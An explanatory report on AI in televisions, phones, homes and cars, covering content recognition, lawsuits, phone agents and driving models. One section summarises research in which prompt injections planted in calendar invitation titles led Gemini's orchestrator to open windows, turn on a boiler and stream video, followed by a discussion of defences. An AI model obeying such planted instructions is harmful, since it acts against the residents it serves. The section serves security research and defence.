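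Next, the software reduces each sample to a *fingerprint*, a short code that stays nearly the same when the picture gets brighter or blurrier. One simple method shrinks the picture to 8 rows of 9 grey squares, compares each square with its right-hand neighbour, and writes 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits, or 8 bytes. Nobody could reconstruct the picture from so little, but two different scenes will rarely produce the same code. A fingerprint of sound can record which frequencies are loudest at each moment.

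The set then sends its fingerprints to a server, which searches a library made from known films, programmes and advertisements for entries that differ in only a few bits. A single match is weak evidence because thousands of films contain a black frame, so the server looks for a run of matches in the right order. Ten in a row can identify the film and the minute being shown. At two fingerprints a second, the set sends about 58 kilobytes an hour, less than a typical photograph, so the owner is unlikely to notice the traffic.

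ACR examines the picture itself, so it works with any app or device that supplies the picture. IAPP's *Automated content recognition technology takes privacy enforcement spotlight* notes that, according to Texas, this includes cable boxes and other equipment plugged into the set. ACR produces a log of what one television showed and when, and advertisers can learn more by combining the log with other records. Thubron, in *Texas sues the 5 biggest Smart TV makers*, writes that the manufacturer Vizio sold viewing data that sometimes included internet addresses, which made it possible to add age, sex, income and house value. Vizio paid $2.2 million in 2017 to settle a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission.

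### What a multimodal assistant could add

ACR recognises only what is in its library, so it cannot identify a home video or a family photograph. A multimodal model could describe either one, including details such as two children in a garden and a birthday cake with six candles. The assistant also receives questions, which reveal more than viewing does. A question might reveal that someone in the room has just been diagnosed with diabetes, where a viewing log might show only that the set played a documentary about it. With voice recognition, the record could include which member of the household asked.

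Other devices could give the television even more information about its users. SlashGear's *Samsung Is Adding Even More AI To Its 2026 TVs* describes a demonstration in which someone asked for a fish recipe, and the television said they had been working out lately and suggested one high in protein.

Cost would discourage a manufacturer from running such a model on every sample. Gemma 3 uses 256 tokens per image, so 7,200 images an hour would come to 1.8 million tokens, whereas an hour of fingerprints takes up 58 kilobytes. But processing one image a minute would take only about 15,000 tokens an hour and still give a fair description of an evening's viewing.

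This is possible but has not been reported. Samsung says its assistant deletes the conversation, including the voice input, when the viewer closes the app. If it does, Samsung can't build a long-term record of the questions, though the outside companies that help answer them have their own policies.

### The Texas lawsuits

On 15 December 2025, Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, sued Samsung, LG, Sony, Hisense and TCL over ACR. He accused them of violating the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act by collecting viewing data without properly informed consent and selling it for advertising. Thubron reports that Texas sought up to $10,000 for each violation, and up to $250,000 for each one affecting a person aged 65 or older.

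Much of the dispute concerns what counts as consent. Owners of Samsung televisions could agree to everything with one click during setup, but according to Texas they needed more than 15 clicks across at least four menus to opt out. Texas also argued that Chinese law could force Hisense and TCL, which are based in China, to hand over Texans' data.

Within days, Texas obtained a temporary order barring Hisense from collecting or sharing ACR data about Texans, as Willkie (2025) reported. A court issued a similar order against Samsung but set it aside a day later.

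Samsung settled on 26 February 2026. It agreed to stop collecting ACR data from Texans without their express consent and to add clearer consent screens (Zuberi, 2026, *Texas AG, Samsung Reach Agreement on Smart TV Data Collection*). Samsung denied wrongdoing. It said in a statement that its earlier notices had complied with state law and that "Samsung TVs do not spy on consumers" (FOX 7 Austin, 2026, *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'*). LG settled on 11 May (Brewer, 2026, *Texas, LG Ink Deal To End Claims Of TV Data Collection*). It must show a pop-up that explains the collection and offer a simple way to opt out. The cases against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still going on at that point (Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures Major Agreement With LG*).

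Both settlements allow ACR to continue with consent, and neither decides whether the old practice was illegal. They also leave open what a company may offer in return for consent. At the end of December, Samsung (2025) was telling owners they had to accept the terms of its Viewing Information Service to use Vision AI Companion. In its statement on the settlement, Samsung uses nearly the same name for the service it had discussed with Texas. Unless Samsung has since changed this condition, an owner who refuses to share viewing data cannot use the assistant, even to ask about the weather.

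### One person's consent for a whole household

A phone usually has one user, who accepts the terms before it collects their data. A television records what everyone watches, including children, lodgers and guests, but only the person who sets it up accepts the terms.

When one person acknowledges the setup of Google's Gemini for TV, every eligible television in that home gets it. It has no off setting, so an owner who doesn't want it has to remove the television from Google Home, the company's app for household devices. The television then uses the older Google Assistant.

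Anyone who picks up the remote can also see material from the account holder's calendar and photos if the account holder has allowed personal results and hasn't set up Voice Match, which recognises voices. Google warns that a similar voice or a recording might get past Voice Match. LG's Voice ID likewise helps to keep profiles apart, but it has to identify the speaker, which gives the set information about who is asking as well as what they watch. It's hard to see how a voice assistant could mix household members' data less without identifying each of them more.

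Google limits Gemini's answers on televisions to adults' profiles, and Samsung also requires users to be at least 18. Children in the room can still see and hear the answers, and one of Google's suggested uses is for a parent to have Gemini explain volcanoes to a third grader, who is about eight.

### Support periods and forced updates

Samsung promises up to seven years of operating-system upgrades for its 2026 televisions, counted from the year of release. LG promises up to five, and ChannelNews' *LG Begins webOS 26 Rollout For Older TVs* reports that this includes the version the set came with. A 2026 set kept for ten years will therefore go without upgrades for about the last three years if it is a Samsung and about the last five if it is an LG. A buyer of last year's model has already lost a year of upgrades. Manufacturers can still issue security fixes after upgrades end, but these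 promises don't oblige them to.

Running the assistant in the cloud helps as a television ages, because the manufacturer can improve the model without replacing the television's chip. It also lets the manufacturer withdraw the assistant. Samsung reserves the right to suspend these services without notice, and its list of partners changed within eight months of the launch.

Updates can also add things that owners didn't ask for. In late 2025, a software update put a Microsoft Copilot icon on the home screens of some LG televisions, with no option to delete it. Engadget's *LG will let you delete the previously unremovable Microsoft Copilot shortcut* reports that the technology site's own staff were among the owners who noticed. LG replied that the icon was only a shortcut to Copilot's website in the television's browser, and that the microphone stayed off unless the user gave permission. It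 promised to let owners delete the icon but gave no date, according to Tom's Hardware's *LG responds swiftly to user backlash*.

If LG's account is right, the shortcut did little harm to anyone's privacy. But the same update system could install an assistant with much deeper access, and the owner's only sure way to refuse would be to disconnect the set, which would also cut it off from security fixes.

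### A botnet of television boxes

A *botnet* is a large group of hacked devices that an attacker controls remotely. In December 2025 XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, described a botnet called Kimwolf, made up mainly of Android television boxes, which plug into a television and stream video. XLab had taken over one of the internet addresses that the devices contacted for instructions, so it could record their connections. On 4 December it counted connections from about 1.83 million internet addresses. The number of devices may differ, because several in one home can share an address and a device's address can change.

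Many of the boxes were cheap models that came with Android Debug Bridge, a remote-control tool for developers, switched on and without a password. The security company Synthient found that the attackers reached them through *residential proxies*, services that route a customer's traffic through other people's home connections. Once inside a home network, the attackers could find a box that wasn't visible from the internet and install their software on it.

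Kimwolf's operators used the boxes to sell proxy access of their own and to knock targets offline by flooding them with traffic. XLab counted 1.7 billion attack commands between 19 and 22 November and estimated the botnet's capacity at close to 30 terabits a second. That is about 17 megabits a second for each of the 1.8 million boxes, which many home connections can supply. The traffic also passes through the networks of the households' internet providers, so an attack can slow service for customers who have no infected device and no connection with the target.

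Kimwolf was conventional malware and did not involve a large model. The attackers got in through a connection that had no password. Most of the boxes were also unlike a new Samsung or LG set, whose maker checks and updates its software. An old set is at more risk if its maker has stopped fixing security flaws, because it may stay connected for years and its owner has no reason to replace it while the picture is still good.

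## Assistants that operate apps, home devices and car cabins

If a television assistant misunderstands a request, the picture may stay too dark. Assistants on phones and in homes can also order food, delete appointments and open windows, so their mistakes can be more serious. In most of these assistants, the model either calls a function that a developer has prepared or reads the screen and taps it as a person would.

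### Function calls

In *function calling*, a developer gives the model a list of functions, with a short description of each and the details it needs, called arguments. A home assistant might have one function that reads the thermostat and another, set_temperature, that takes a room and a number of degrees. When the user asks for a slightly cooler bedroom, the model calls the thermostat function, and the software adds the result, 21 degrees, to the model's input. The model then writes set_temperature(bedroom, 19). The model's output is only text, so ordinary software reads it, checks that 19 degrees is within the permitted range and sends the command to the heating.

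Even a very small model can carry out simple requests. FunctionGemma has 270 million parameters, roughly an eighth of Gemma 4 E2B's effective size. Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions* describes a demonstration app that uses the model to turn on the flashlight, add a contact or create a calendar event without an internet connection. VentureBeat reports that extra training on such requests raised accuracy from 58% to 85% in Google's own test. Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma* gives the gain as 47%, which is the relative increase. The trained model still gets about one request in seven wrong. Google DeepMind suggests that it could handle common commands and pass harder ones to a larger model, but the system would have to identify which ones are hard.

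An assistant of this kind can use only the functions on its list. If the list has no function for opening the front door, the model can't open it, whatever it writes. But the assistant also can't operate an app whose developer hasn't supplied any functions.

### Reading the screen and tapping

A screen-control agent doesn't need the app developer's help. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, describes each step with this formula:

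(*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = π(*I*, *o*ₜ, *h*ₜ)

At each step *t*, the model π takes the user's instruction *I*, an observation *o*ₜ, usually a screenshot, and the record of earlier steps *h*ₜ. It produces some reasoning *r*ₜ and an action *a*ₜ, which can be a tap at a given point, typed text, a press of the back button or a question to the user. The software carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and runs the model again until the model ends the task.

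Mistakes add up because each tap depends on the ones before it. If an agent gets 98% of its steps right and never recovers from an error, it will finish 67% of 20-step tasks and 36% of 50-step tasks. Alibaba's team found that models often tap an icon next to the right one or misread an order such as "the newest". Developers therefore try to teach agents to recover from errors. The agent in the Hy Vision Team's *HyMobileAgent* (2026) writes down the result it expects from each action. If it repeats an action three times in a row, it must consider other routes before continuing.

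### How often phone agents succeed

AndroidWorld, a standard benchmark, has 116 tasks in 20 apps on a simulated phone. It no longer distinguishes between the best systems. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports that five systems score 100% on the public leaderboard, compared with 80% for people, although all five scores are self-reported, single-trial results.

MobileWorld is harder, with longer tasks that often involve several apps. Some agents skip the screen and type commands to the phone's operating system instead. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), the best of these completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld but only 51.9% of MobileWorld. In July 2026, Alibaba's team published these success rates for agents that use the screen:

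| Model | MobileWorld, % (simulated phone, 117 tasks) | MobileWorld-Real, % (real phones, 409 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent, 27 billion parameters | 82.1 | 92.2 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent, 35 billion, 3 billion active | 65.0 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1 | 86.2 |

The scores for real phones probably overstate how well the agents work. Alibaba's team, which built both MobileWorld-Real and the winning model, left out runs that failed because of an expired login, a CAPTCHA or a lost connection, though a phone's owner would count those as failures too. The test also avoids tasks that depend on a particular bank card or past order, because the team couldn't reliably restore those conditions. Five copies of a vision-language model judged each run by majority vote and agreed with human experts on 92.8%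 of 666 runs. The judge's error rate is about as high as the winner's failure rate, so small differences between models mean little.

The Hy Vision Team's agent scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld but completed only 42% of tasks in the team's own test on real phones. Seed 2.0 Pro, a larger general-purpose model, did only slightly better on the real phones, at 44.7%. Success depends so much on the tasks chosen that no single figure can show how reliable phone agents are.

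*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) points out that a final score can also miss errors made along the way. An agent that messages the wrong friend and then the right one could pass a test that checks only for the right message.

The best of these agents are also too large to run well on a phone. The version of Qwen-UI-Agent with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, is about the same size as the model that Shams ran on an iPhone at two to three tokens a second. At that speed, a task of 20 steps of 100 tokens each would take 11 to 17 minutes, not counting the time to process screenshots.

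### The Doubao phone

In December 2025 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant. The limited edition cost 3,499 yuan, about $500, and sold out immediately, according to Caixin Global (2025). Users could ask for something aloud, and the assistant would operate several apps to compare prices, place an order or reply to a message.

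To make this possible, the phone gave the assistant INJECT_EVENTS, a permission manufacturers normally reserve for their own system software, as Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* explains. The permission lets software send taps to any app as though a finger had touched the screen.

WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, soon logged users out with a warning about an abnormal login environment, and the apps of two large banks displayed instructions to disable the assistant, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*. The restrictions spread to the shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and the game Honor of Kings. WeChat denied any deliberate action and said users might have triggered its existing security controls.

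That is plausible. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) also attributes the warnings to the way the assistant imitated a person's taps. Malware that takes over a phone can do the same, and a bank may be unable to tell it from the assistant. But app companies also had a commercial motive. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, warned that agents reduce the time people spend in apps and so threaten advertising revenue. He was also surprised that ZTE had granted such broad permissions without the app developers' consent.

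ByteDance backed down and restricted the assistant's use in finance, games and rewards. Varakantham thinks agents and apps could coexist if app companies offered paid interfaces and received a share of the revenue. Phone agents would then return to using function calls, and each app's developer would decide what the assistant may do and how much to charge.

### Planted text that opened a window

Google's Gemini assistant controls home devices through function calls. A main model, the orchestrator, plans the work and passes each step to an agent for one service, such as Gmail, Google Calendar or Google Home. The Home agent can operate lights, thermostats, locks and other appliances. As a precaution, only the orchestrator may start an agent. Each agent also keeps its working data private and returns only its output.

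Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that an agent's output could carry a prompt injection attack. They planted instructions in ordinary items, mostly the titles of calendar invitations. An attacker needed only the victim's email address, provided the victim's calendar settings let the invitation through. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent returned the titles, and the orchestrator read the planted text along with the user's request. After another harmless message from the user, the orchestrator started the Home agent, which opened the windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights. On Android phones, the same method started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, and sent meeting titles to a server the researchers controlled. They ran all the experiments on their own accounts.

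The study rates 14 scenarios with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Each scenario gets an impact rating for the worst harm it could do to the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, which cover factors such as the skill and equipment an attacker needs. The study rates turning on the boiler as "high" and opening a window as "critical", because a burglar could climb in through the window or someone could photograph the resident.

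Nassi and colleagues say that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their list puts ten of 14, or 71%, in that range. The ratings are their judgements, and the demonstrations don't measure how often an attempt fails. They didn't carry out the disinformation scenario because another researcher had already demonstrated it. Still, the physical attacks worked on a product that people were using and required no special equipment or expert knowledge of AI.

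The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. By late June, Google was asking users to confirm more of the risky operations, including control of devices. It had also improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier, a model that tries to filter out malicious instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations and found its defences robust, but it gives no figures.

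Nassi and colleagues estimated, but did not test, how much their proposed defences would help. They estimated that, with these defences in place, an attacker would need expert skills, a cluster of powerful processors and several months. This would lower the average likelihood from 2.5 to 1.17 and the window scenario's rating from "critical" to "medium". The result is fragile because 1.17 is just below 1.2, the upper limit for "unlikely". If the attacker could prepare in under a month, the average would be 1.33 and the scenario's rating would rise to "high".

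### Defences and what they cost

With confirmation, the assistant has to ask the user before it acts, for example before it opens a window. Ordinary software should write the question from the actual function call, because planted text could lead the model to describe the action as something else. But if the user has to approve every light, the wall switch is quicker, and the user may start approving requests out of habit. It makes more sense for the assistant to ask about windows, locks and payments, and to switch the lights without asking, because a mistake there is easy to reverse.

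Confirmation is harder to enforce when an agent taps the screen than when it calls functions. Software can intercept every call to a function that opens windows, but the effect of a tap depends on what is on the screen. Asking the user is one of the actions Qwen-UI-Agent can take, and its developers intend it to ask before a payment. A model that doesn't recognise the payment screen may tap without asking.

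Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data addresses the cause of prompt injection more directly, and the software around the model has to do this. Nassi and colleagues propose that once an assistant has read outside material, it should need the user's approval to start another agent. This would have stopped the invitation from opening the window without the user's knowledge. It would also interrupt a request to warm up the house before the first guest arrives by asking for approval, because the assistant has to read the calendar to find the arrival time.

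Another proposal is to run a request with and without the outside material and check with the user when the resulting actions differ. This needs about twice the computing. It would also interrupt the request about the guest, where the calendar is supposed to affect the heating. A classifier interrupts the user less, but it can miss an attack or block a harmless email that contains instructions.

Narrow permissions give the firmest protection. If the owner disconnects the windows from the assistant, no planted text can make the assistant open them, but the owner loses the feature. Finer limits keep more of a feature. For example, a heating function that accepts only 16 to 23 degrees still covers nearly everything people ask for. Nassi and colleagues advise users to grant as few permissions as possible but don't rely on this in their estimate, because most users aren't security experts. They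 also recommend a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort, since it depends on the user noticing the attack.

Assistants that start work on their own will make these choices harder. Alibaba's software can read a notification about a cancelled flight, look for alternatives, check the user's schedule and present a plan. The user has to approve any booking, payment or message. Nassi and colleagues warn that when an assistant processes incoming messages automatically, an attacker no longer has to wait for the user to ask a question.

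### Talking to an assistant in the car

Voice assistants in cars mostly handle navigation, calls and entertainment, and carmakers' own versions usually add comfort functions such as heating. These assistants are separate from the models that steer. As in a home, a carmaker can prevent an assistant from controlling the brakes or headlights by leaving them off the list of functions it can use. But in a car, even a harmless function can distract the driver. Approving an action on a screen is also riskier than at home, because the driver has to look away from the road.

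In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) measured this distraction on public roads in Maryland. Two of the five authors work for Google and the other three for the consulting firm Exponent. They recruited 32 drivers and excluded six. While driving, participants used a pre-release version of Gemini Live, Google's conversational assistant, on the car's screen, made hands-free calls, and did a demanding memory exercise. For comparison, they also drove with only the navigation display.

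A device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver had to press a button on one finger within 2.5 seconds. The more the task occupied the driver's mind, the more vibrations they missed. Glasses with cameras recorded how long the driver looked at the screen.

| Task while driving | Signals missed | Average glance at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Following the navigation display only | 28.7% | 0.58 s |
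| Hands-free call | 43.1% | 0.60 s |
| One question to Gemini Live | 44.5% | 0.70 s |
| Conversation with Gemini Live | 43.0% | 0.63 s |
| Memory exercise | 52.3% | 0.48 s |

Talking to Gemini Live was about as distracting as a phone call, and drivers missed 50% more signals than when they only followed directions. Longer conversations, up to 14 exchanges or six minutes, were no more distracting. Glances away from the road averaged well under the two-second limit in guidelines from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The guidelines also limit the total time spent looking away to 12 seconds per task, and only the single questions met that limit. However, NHTSA wrote the guidelines for screens and buttons and has not published any for voice assistants.

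Monk and colleagues conclude that their results support the safe use of such assistants in cars. That conclusion depends on the comparison with hands-free calls, which studies of everyday driving have not linked to more crashes, perhaps because drivers slow down or stop talking when traffic gets difficult. It is not known whether they do the same with an assistant. The test also distinguishes poorly between tasks of moderate difficulty, so it could have missed a real difference between Gemini and a phone call. The drivers already used voice assistants at least three times a week, and they drove only on non-highway roads with speed limits of 45 miles an hour or less.

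An assistant that operates things may be more distracting than one that only talks, because the driver has to check what it did and correct its mistakes. The distraction may also continue after the command is finished. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* (2015) tested how much mental effort common tasks took on the infotainment systems of ten new cars, years before such systems had large models. According to Automotive Fleet, distraction could last up to 27 seconds after a driver used a voice command to dial, change the music or send a text, long enough for a car to travel more than half a kilometre at 45 miles an hour.

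## Cars: driving with vision-language-action models

The software that steers and brakes a car is separate from its voice assistant. In some new cars, this driving software includes a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in camera images and words and outputs a path for the car to follow. The chipmaker Nvidia publishes such models for carmakers to adapt. The Chinese carmakers XPeng and Li Auto sell cars that use their own VLA models, but drivers of these cars still have to watch the road.

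### Levels of driving automation

The industry measures how much of the driving a car does on a scale from SAE International, an engineers' association:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road all the time and corrects mistakes |
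| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, while those conditions last |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing |

Level 2 systems range from those that hold a lane on a motorway to those that drive across a city. Mercedes-Benz calls its new city system "advanced Level 2", but Kelley Blue Book's *Mercedes Unveils Partial Self-Driving on City Streets* notes that the official scale has no such category. Even at Level 2, the software steers and brakes without waiting for the driver's approval, so it is closed-loop control with the driver as the fallback.

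A driving system at a lower automation level can handle more situations than one at a higher level. Mercedes's older system, Drive Pilot, works at Level 3, and electrive's *New driving assistant from Mercedes available in Germany from late 2026* (2026) describes its typical use as following a truck on the motorway at up to 95 km/h. The new Level 2 system, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, handles intersections and city traffic. It is also cheaper because it doesn't need lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. According to heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++*, a manufacturer's responsibility grows with each level. At Level 2 the driver remains responsible, which makes it easier for a company to offer the system on difficult roads.

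### From separate modules to one network

Older self-driving software is a chain of modules. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces this design back to the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government contest for driverless cars. A perception module finds the objects around the car, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead. A prediction module estimates where she will be over the next few seconds, a planning module chooses a path that leaves her enough room, and a control module turns that path into steering and braking. Engineers can test and repair each module separately, but each module passes on only a summary. If the perception module outputs only "cyclist" when she is carrying a ladder, the planning module receives no information about the ladder.

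End-to-end driving replaces most of the chain with one neural network that goes from sensor data to a path. Developers train it mainly on recordings of human drivers, so it learns to take the path a person would have taken. The ladder can now affect the path, because no engineer has decided in advance which details to pass on. Rare events remain a problem: if the recordings contain thousands of red lights but only two police officers waving cars through one, the network will probably stop for the light even when an officer waves the car on. Jiang and colleagues also cite tests in which adding training data helped less and less, and note that engineers find it hard to work out why such a network made a mistake.

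The internet data used to train a vision-language model probably includes many examples of police officers directing traffic. Researchers first used these models to describe the scene while other software drove. A vision-language-action (VLA) model also produces the car's path.

### How Alpamayo gets from pictures to a path

Nvidia has published the weights of its Alpamayo models and a detailed paper on the first one. Cao, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Alpamayo-R1*, write the task as a sequence, in which each part depends on everything before it:

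[camera images, the car's recent motion, reason, path]

The first Alpamayo model takes in four frames from each of four cameras, according to Nvidia (2026). An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, so the 16 frames make 2,560 tokens at that resolution. A phone would need about 0.7 seconds to process them, but a car needs a new path about ten times a second.

The model then writes a short reason, for example that the car is moving to the right to avoid construction barriers. After that comes the path, which consists of 64 points a tenth of a second apart and so covers the next 6.4 seconds. For each interval the model gives an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ* (one divided by the radius of the bend). Ordinary equations of motion turn these into a speed *v* and a heading *θ*:

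*v*ᵢ₊₁ = *v*ᵢ + 0.1 *a*ᵢ

*θ*ᵢ₊₁ = *θ*ᵢ + 0.1 *κ*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + 0.005 *κ*ᵢ*a*ᵢ

For example, a car might be travelling at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) around a bend with a radius of 50 metres, so *κ* is 0.02, and braking at 2 m/s². A tenth of a second later, it is travelling at 9.8 metres a second and has turned 0.0198 radians, or just over one degree. A path built this way can't jump sideways, whereas a list of freely chosen points could.

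During training, the model learns to write these numbers as tokens, as some robot models do. On the road, a smaller network called the action expert produces them instead. It starts from random accelerations and curvatures and refines the whole path in five or ten steps, using the larger model's internal record of the images and the reason. In a comparison by Cao and colleagues, acceleration stayed within a comfortable range on 97% of the paths made this way, against 44% of those written token by token.

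In earlier training datasets, many explanations of driving decisions were vague ("be cautious"), irrelevant ("it is sunny") or based on events that came later in the video. Cao and colleagues built a set of 700,000 clips in which each explanation names a decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and includes only causes the cameras had already recorded. People labelled some clips and AI models labelled the rest.

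The published models are too big for a car. Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters, and Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights came out on 4 August 2026, has 34 billion. The larger model used about 76 GB of memory in Nvidia's test, more than the 64 GB in DRIVE AGX Thor, Nvidia's newest in-car computer. Nvidia therefore describes the Alpamayo models as teacher models that run in the cloud. Carmakers can distil them into smaller models for the car, the method Apple used for its phones. Nvidia expects the first production cars with distilled models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

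### Milliseconds and metres

A car at 120 km/h covers 33 metres in a second, or 3.3 metres in 100 milliseconds. Cao and colleagues timed Alpamayo-R1 on a workstation graphics card with and without the written reason:

| What the model does | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Produces a path only | 29 ms | 1.0 m |
| Writes a reason of 40 tokens, then produces a path | 99 ms | 3.3 m |
| Writes the reason and also writes the path as tokens | 312 ms | 10.4 m |

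Generating the reason takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds. Cao and colleagues put the usual limit for real-time driving at 100 milliseconds, so one more token, which takes 1.75 milliseconds, would push the total over the limit. Thor will probably be slower than the workstation card because it uses the same kind of memory as a phone, though the distilled model will be smaller, which helps. Nvidia's 99 milliseconds therefore don't show how fast the system will run in a production car.

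While the model generates its output, the car keeps following the last path, so the delay matters only if something has changed since. A tenth of a second is short compared with the time a human driver needs to brake for something unexpected, which is around a second. But the two delays add up when a Level 2 driver has to notice the software's mistake and then react to it, as may happen.

### A slow adviser and a fast planner

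Alpamayo generates the reason and then the path in one sequence, so the car has to wait for the reason every time. Another design uses two models. A large vision-language model processes the scene and outputs advice every second or so, while a small, fast planner produces a new path ten times a second. A car at 120 km/h may travel 33 metres before the advice arrives. Advice such as "Roadworks ahead, move to the left lane" will still be useful after that delay, but a warning that a child is running into the road will come too late, so the fast planner has to avoid the child without it.

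Li Auto used this design in 2024. Its cars ran an end-to-end planner on one Nvidia processor and a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters on another. In 2025 the company began to replace the pair with a single VLA model. Li Auto's system works at Level 2, so the driver supervises.

XPeng's VLA 2.0, by contrast, skips the step in which the model puts what it sees into words. It turns images into internal tokens with no text form, then turns those into actions, as Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi, auto volanti e robotaxi* reports from the launch event in November 2025. The model has billions of parameters, and XPeng says it trained on nearly 100 million clips of real driving. It runs in the car on three of XPeng's own Turing chips, together rated at 2,250 TOPS (trillion operations a second). XPeng rolled it out in March 2026, according to its *AI Transforms the World* (2026).

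In November 2026, XPeng (2026) announced its VLA 3.0 architecture, which brings language back in a separate layer. VLA 2.0 still handles quick reactions, while a slower system above it plans complex tasks using language and images. A third layer coordinates the hardware. XPeng's cars and Nvidia's models now both use language, but XPeng's fast layer can react without waiting for the language layer.

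A reporter from Il Messaggero tried VLA 2.0 in Beijing in April 2026. In *XPeng, la futura P7 a guida autonoma*, he describes the car creeping along a narrow street at 1 km/h among mopeds and pedestrians, sometimes giving way and sometimes pushing through, where other systems would have stopped and waited. It also cut sharply across three lanes to make a turn. Both manoeuvres impressed him. The drive was short and arranged around a motor show, so it shows what the system can do in favourable conditions but very little about how often it fails.

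### What drives the Mercedes-Benz CLA

The Mercedes CLA is the car most often linked with Alpamayo. In January 2026, Electrek's *Nvidia unveils open-source AI for autonomous driving* reported that the technology would ship in the CLA within weeks. In October, Fakti.bg's *Mercedes launches MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany* still listed "Alpamayo Stack software" as part of the Mercedes system.

Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia are more cautious in their own publications. According to Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, the system uses ten cameras, five radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors and a computer rated at up to 254 trillion operations a second (TOPS). The page names Nvidia as a partner but doesn't mention Alpamayo. Nvidia says its distilled Alpamayo models run on Thor, which it rates at up to 2,000 TOPS. That is about eight times as many, though the ratio is rough because the two ratings may use different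 number formats. Nvidia also lists Mercedes among the customers for its in-car computers and warns readers not to assume that these companies use Alpamayo. The CLA certainly has an end-to-end AI driver. Alpamayo may have helped to train it, but there is no good evidence that the car writes out reasons as it drives.

The launch dates have slipped as well. In January, Nvidia promised a US launch by the end of 2026. CBT News' *Mercedes-Benz to roll out urban assisted driving in Germany* (2026) reported that a limited version was already on sale in the US for $1,950. Mercedes's page, updated in November, gives a launch date of the first half of 2027 for both Germany and the US. Before that, selected customers were to try it in Stuttgart and Munich from the end of 2026, and others in California. The limited version may have lacked the city functions, which would explain the contradiction.

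The MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO system has been available in China since the new CLA went on sale there. It runs software from Momenta, a Chinese company, and a future model will use software from the British company Wayve. The version in Germany shares only the name and some of the hardware, so a good safety record in China would be weak evidence that the German version is safe.

### A conventional system alongside the learned one

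In the CLA, Nvidia runs the AI driver alongside what it calls a classical safety stack. According to Nvidia's post on the car's Euro NCAP award, this stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. It belongs to Halos, Nvidia's collection of safety technology, which is supposed to keep the car within defined limits. UA.News' *Mercedes-Benz to launch urban driver assistance system in 2027* calls the stack deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output.

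In general, the AI driver proposes a path, and conventional software uses its own list of nearby objects to calculate whether the path keeps enough distance from each of them. If the path would end two metres into the back of a parked lorry, the software brakes or substitutes a safer path. It doesn't need to identify why the AI driver made the mistake, and engineers can check its rules line by line. Nvidia doesn't explain in its posts on the CLA exactly when the conventional system overrules the AI driver, or how often it has done so.

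Such a system protects best against the mistakes its rules cover. It can catch a path that leads into a lorry, because a lorry is easy to detect and hitting one is always wrong. It would probably not catch the car driving smoothly past a police officer's raised hand, since the path is clear. The two systems could also fail together if low sun blinds the cameras that both rely on. The radars reduce this risk, because sunlight doesn't affect them.

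Nvidia cites outside assessments to support its case. Its operating system for cars meets the strictest grade of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV, the software in the CLA, against UN requirements for complex electronic systems. The CLA also achieved the highest overall score of the cars that Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test programme, tested in 2025. Euro NCAP's tests cover crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, but not how well a car drives itself through a city.

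### What the tests found

Most of the published evidence for reasoning in VLA models comes from Nvidia. Cao and colleagues trained two versions of a 500-million-parameter model on the same driving clips, one with written reasons and one without, and tested both in two ways.

In an open-loop test, the model sees a recording and predicts a path, which the researchers compare with the path the human driver took. On difficult scenes, the average error over six seconds fell from 0.99 to 0.87 metres when the model wrote reasons. On ordinary scenes it fell less, from 0.83 to 0.79 metres. These figures understate the error, both with and without reasons, because they count only the best of six predicted paths and a car can follow only one. When the researchers instead scored the path the model rated most likely, the error was around two metres.

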